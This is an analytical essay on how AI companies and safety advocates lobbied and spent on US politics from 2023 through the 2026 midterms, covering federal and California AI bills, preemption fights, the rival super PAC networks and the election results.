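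The AP described a softer kind of lobbying, in which lobbyists brought slides and briefing papers and explained how the technology worked. Craig Albright, the Software Alliance's top lobbyist, said that his group mainly educated members of Congress and that the members wanted this. According to the AP, the lobbyists' main aim was to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need a law like the European Union's AI Act. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said he had not yet heard anyone defend the EU's approach.

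Safety advocates also used the method. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called it "incredibly powerful" because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote on any bill. It can escape disclosure for the same reason, since a briefing on how language models work may shape a member's later views on licensing without mentioning a specific law.

Max Tegmark complained to the AP that academics could not compete with lobbying on this scale. The AP identified him as an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he is also president of the Future of Life Institute, so he was involved in the debate himself. The AP disclosed that its AI coverage is partly funded by the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, and said that it alone was responsible for the content. Nothing in the story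 suggests otherwise, although POLITICO had asked readers to be wary of a similar arrangement in which Open Philanthropy paid for fellows.

Wei and colleagues finished their 17 expert interviews in February 2024, three months before Bordelon's article, so the article can't have influenced the experts' answers. Interviewees in 15 of the 17 named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel of industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten named influence through academia, and nine named the way companies withhold or select information. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

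Several details match Bordelon's account. Three interviewees said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, which is what IBM meant by precision regulation. Others had heard that regulation would cause the US to lose an arms race with China, or that open source drove growth. One congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose models.

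Only three of the 17 people discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, although this was the main charge that IBM, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz made against OpenAI. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Far more of the 17 worried about weak rules.

The study is better evidence of how industry tried to influence policy than of whether it succeeded. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through searches, lists of experts and their own contacts. Only two interviewees had worked in Congress, and four were from Europe. Wei, the RAND fellow, conducted every interview and showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered. The table may have prompted some answers. The team did seek out people with different views, but not people from AI developers.

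Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She argues that senators adopted the industry's ideas, often without the qualifications. For instance, Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

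Another of her examples is weaker. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and the executive at the third, that September. The phrase is also a cliché that either could have picked up anywhere. Her witness totals are inconsistent too, since she says in one place that ten out of sixteen witnesses came from the industry and in another that there were 21 witnesses in total.

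### What happened to the bills

On 15 May 2024, three days after Bordelon's article, Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy with Heinrich, Rounds and Young. It called for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach at least $32 billion a year. The senators asked committees to work out when the government should require tests of a model before its release, and to study the differences between open and closed models. The roadmap did not propose licensing, which had been part of the framework Blumenthal and Hawley put forward the previous autumn. That framework never reached a vote.

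The bill Cantwell and Young introduced in April 2024 was also milder than the licensing plan POLITICO had attributed to them. It would have given the government's new AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July, but the full Senate never voted on it. In December, a group led by Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, introduced a tougher bill that would have set up an office to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. That Congress had only about two weeks left, so the bill had no realistic chance of passing, regardless of lobbying.

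The administration also moved towards the open-weight companies' position. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency gave the advice Biden had requested in his order, recommending that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

The House AI task force led by Lieu and Obernolte published its report on 17 December 2024. The report favoured step-by-step legislation, with existing regulators handling AI in their own fields, and found little evidence so far for restricting open models. IBM could have endorsed most of this, but Obernolte was already a sceptic, so the report is weak evidence that lobbying had changed minds.

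California came much closer to regulating frontier models. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if it caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. They would not have needed a licence. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should be federal. The legislature passed it by wide margins in August.

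Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is close to IBM's argument for precision regulation. Newsom signed several other AI bills that year, including one that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

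### Lobbying and the other explanations

The AP reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced, though lobbyists have a reason to take credit when a bill fails. Tanglis and O'Grady go further and say that the surge in lobbyists "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but they didn't test that claim.

Gridlock explains much of why AI bills failed in 2024. Microsoft supported the CREATE AI Act, which would have helped researchers get computing power and data, and OpenAI supported a bill to give the government a permanent centre for AI safety work. Neither became law that year. Since the companies couldn't get the bills they wanted, the failure of bills they disliked is weak evidence of their power. Still, gridlock helps whoever prefers no law. Stopping a bill takes much less effort than passing one, and IBM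 and Meta needed only to make a few members doubtful.

The election further reduced the chances of passing AI legislation. By September, the AP thought neither house was likely to pass any before November, including rules on fake images and audio of candidates, which were unrelated to frontier models. Donald Trump was campaigning on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order, which gave Republicans a reason to wait.

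But Congress could still act that year when its members agreed about a danger. In April it passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban on the app in the United States, although ByteDance spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying in 2024. The Kids Online Safety Act, which most large tech companies opposed, passed the Senate 91 to 3 but died in the House. Minkin quotes a colleague at Issue One who blames the bill's failure on tech companies' money, though House leaders had also raised concerns about free speech.

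There was no such agreement on frontier models. Nobody had yet shown Congress the specific harm that Lieu asked for in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. This seems to best explain why the roadmap and the task force left out licensing, while gridlock better explains why even modest bills failed. Lobbying probably strengthened doubts that some members already had, but the evidence from 2024 doesn't show that it created them.

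One party controlled both California's legislature and the governor's office, so partisan gridlock can't explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The companies' objections may well have influenced him, but he gave reasons of his own, and many academics and members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill. The clearest evidence of a company's influence is in the bill's text, and that company, Anthropic, was not part of the IBM and Meta campaign. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

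## AI money and influence from 2025 to the 2026 midterms

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. He made David Sacks, a venture capital investor, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a senior policy adviser on AI.

Ben Horowitz complained in January 2024 that his side had arrived late in Washington. Two years later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly called his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, before anyone else outside government when they were considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. They consulted Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. This account comes from current and former aides, who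 should know whom they called, but it doesn't show how often they took the firm's advice.

Spending on lobbyists also rose. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Some of the $130 million probably paid for work on other issues. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases. Tanglis and O'Grady found 3,570 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025, 15 per cent more than in 2024 and about 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring.

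Lobbying may have mattered less than these figures suggest, because the White House was making most of the decisions. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, the administration was so keen for the leading AI companies to succeed that it largely drowned out talk of regulating them. Axios also wrote that super PACs and gifts to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom might now achieve more than traditional lobbying.

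Anthropic still increased its lobbying, spending more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Meta nearly $6 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. The ratio of Meta's spending to Anthropic's fell from more than 30 to 1 in 2024 to about 3 to 1 by mid-2026.

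### The fight over state laws

Much of the industry wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a version in the Senate. Several Republican governors and senators objected, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried and failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn.

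In 2024, gridlock had helped the companies by stopping bills they disliked, but now they needed Congress to pass something. The vote was 99 to 1 not because of gridlock but because most senators had decided that blocking state laws without replacing them with a federal law was a bad idea, or at least that voting for it would look bad on their record.

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. California's SB 53, for instance, still required developers to publish a transparency report when they released a new frontier model. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*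 argued that the order defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states and would make AI an issue in the race for Congress.

By June 2026, Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing for a preemption law, according to a statement by the advocacy group Demand Progress in Radio Free's *New website tracks AI dark money campaign spending* (2026). Prospects for any federal AI law before the election were poor. Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition to one bill because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical of it too.

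### From lobbying to super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI companies and their investors copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency firms used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how an industry using this method builds a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. If the fund is large enough, lawmakers may change their behaviour even if the group spends little of it.

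Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had pledged in 2023 to support candidates, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group wanted light regulation and a single national standard for AI, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). It supported Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

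In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks tech companies' election spending, later put the total at $75.8 million, but it counted only the network's three super PACs. The larger figure also covers affiliates such as Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and may include pledges.

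Meta set up its own super PACs, mainly for state politics. They had spent $1.9 million by 22 June 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker. That is far less than the $26.3 million it recorded for Leading the Future, but the tracker may have missed some spending in state races.

Safety advocates responded with Public First, which campaigned for stronger safeguards. It also had an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related non-profit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections, so the $40 million does not count as campaign spending, although a gift of that size can still free other donors'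 money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC side.

In 2023, Bordelon linked both OpenAI and Anthropic to the safety network through Open Philanthropy, and Altman was asking Congress for licensing. By 2026, OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz were among the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic was funding the opposing side. The division between open-weight and closed-model companies, which had shaped the 2024 debate, could not explain this split, since both companies kept their leading models closed.

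The companies were not united internally, however. Brockman gave as an individual, and some OpenAI employees helped fund Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared some interests. Tanglis and O'Grady list both as members of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies for the data centers where AI companies train and run their models.

### The New York primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The race drew more than $40 million of outside money from all sources and was the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

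Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future defeated the author of a law it disliked but did not get a friendlier member of Congress. It may have hoped to frighten other legislators out of writing similar laws. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost, so the race is poor evidence that either side could buy a seat.

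Both networks then cut back. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 per cent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. If voters dislike an industry, its support can hurt a candidate in a close race. That October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

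### How much each side spent

Published totals for the election range from $29 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different groups. The largest, from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines AI with cryptocurrency. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million. Subtracting that leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches the $79 million that Sataua and Stan take from White's tracker.

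| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together (White) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua) |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, as recorded by 6 November (Gage) |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only (Sledge) |
| $29 million | Pro-AI groups only, late October (Rouhandeh) |

Gage's totals are the most useful for comparing the sides. Groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes Guardrails Alliance, which drew on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which had leaders from Democratic politics. Both were separate from Public First and more hostile to AI companies.

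The side that wanted more regulation spent more on the election, although corporations still did most of the lobbying. Leading the Future could have closed the gap in election spending with the money it had left, just over $20 million.

### How the candidates did

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. A few days later, Gage counted a gain of more than 40 House seats. A swing this large makes it hard to judge any group's spending, since almost everyone who backed Republicans in close races lost.

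Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Estimates of what pro-AI groups spent on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, probably because they cover different groups and filings. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. The network also backed Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

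Leading the Future's network did badly on election night, but Gage's conclusion that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered depends on which races count as competitive. Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who won by five points in a race that Sataua lists among the most competitive. Public First's Republican arm had spent $857,000 on his opponent, Scott Singer, so the industry's side won that contest directly. According to White, Leading the Future's money for Buckhout went to her primary, which she won.

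An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all four of whom lost. In Michigan, it spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, who lost to Abdul El-Sayed. El-Sayed's AI platform went further than Bernie Sanders's, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

Public First sought support in both parties, but most of its winning candidates were Democrats. The Democrats it backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and won a safely Democratic seat in San Francisco. Four of its Republicans lost: Singer, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Rhett Marques in Alabama. The only Republican it backed who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

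Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* mentions the newsletter's own report that Public First had hidden its support for a Colorado Democrat behind a Latino-focused PAC. The charge of covert influence fits this case better than it fit the Horizon fellowships.

All 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed lost, according to Gage's count, which lists Ohio's Jon Husted under both groups. Gage cautions against reading too much into this, because most of them were Republicans in a year when Republicans were losing everywhere. The loss of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to the national swing, but one race isn't enough to show that the groups' spending caused it.

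### The data-centre votes

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city charter. Semafor gave a lower count of more than 30 localities in nine states, but it published the day after the election.

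These votes are clearer evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because voters were deciding only about data centres and the result didn't depend on a candidate's party. But someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or water use and have no view on whether the government should test frontier models. The votes therefore don't show support for the rules that safety advocates wanted, though they may have helped those advocates by making politicians less willing to side with AI companies.

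### What the election was about

Leading the Future said its work would span several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It had told Axios in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which would explain why it spent mostly on safe seats, since candidates who were going to win anyway may still remember who helped them. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and points out that it also produces a flattering success rate. Fairshake, for example, advertised wins in 86 of 93 races, although about half of its money had gone to losing candidates.

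Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That was generous to itself, given how its Republicans did.

Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and tech. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against tech companies or data centres. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

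The exit poll shows that voters cared about AI, but not how many voted differently because of it, and a voter can call several issues major. Hashim's reading seems more likely for most congressional races, since Democrats made large gains almost everywhere and AI groups spent money on only 68 House and Senate races. AI may have mattered more in South Carolina, where Andrews made data centres part of her attack on Graham.

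### What changes in Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. They can also investigate the administration and block its nominees in the Senate. Hashim expected Congress to pass a frontier-model bill in the first few months of the year, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. Government approval would amount to licensing, which Obernolte opposed. Hashim once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he may be more inclined than most to expect such a law. But he had good reason to think members would now be less afraid of Leading the Future.

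Some Republicans also wanted their party to change course. Spicer (2026), press secretary in Trump's first term, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should pass a law before 2028.

Trump must still sign any bill, and he can keep or withdraw his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Hashim thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, especially if AI companies softened their opposition. Reuters reported that Trump said early in November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Given these statements, he might accept a modest bill, but probably not one that requires government approval of models.

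Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Hashim's highest estimates gave Democrats 56 senators and 261 House members. Even then, 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members would have to vote with every Democrat.
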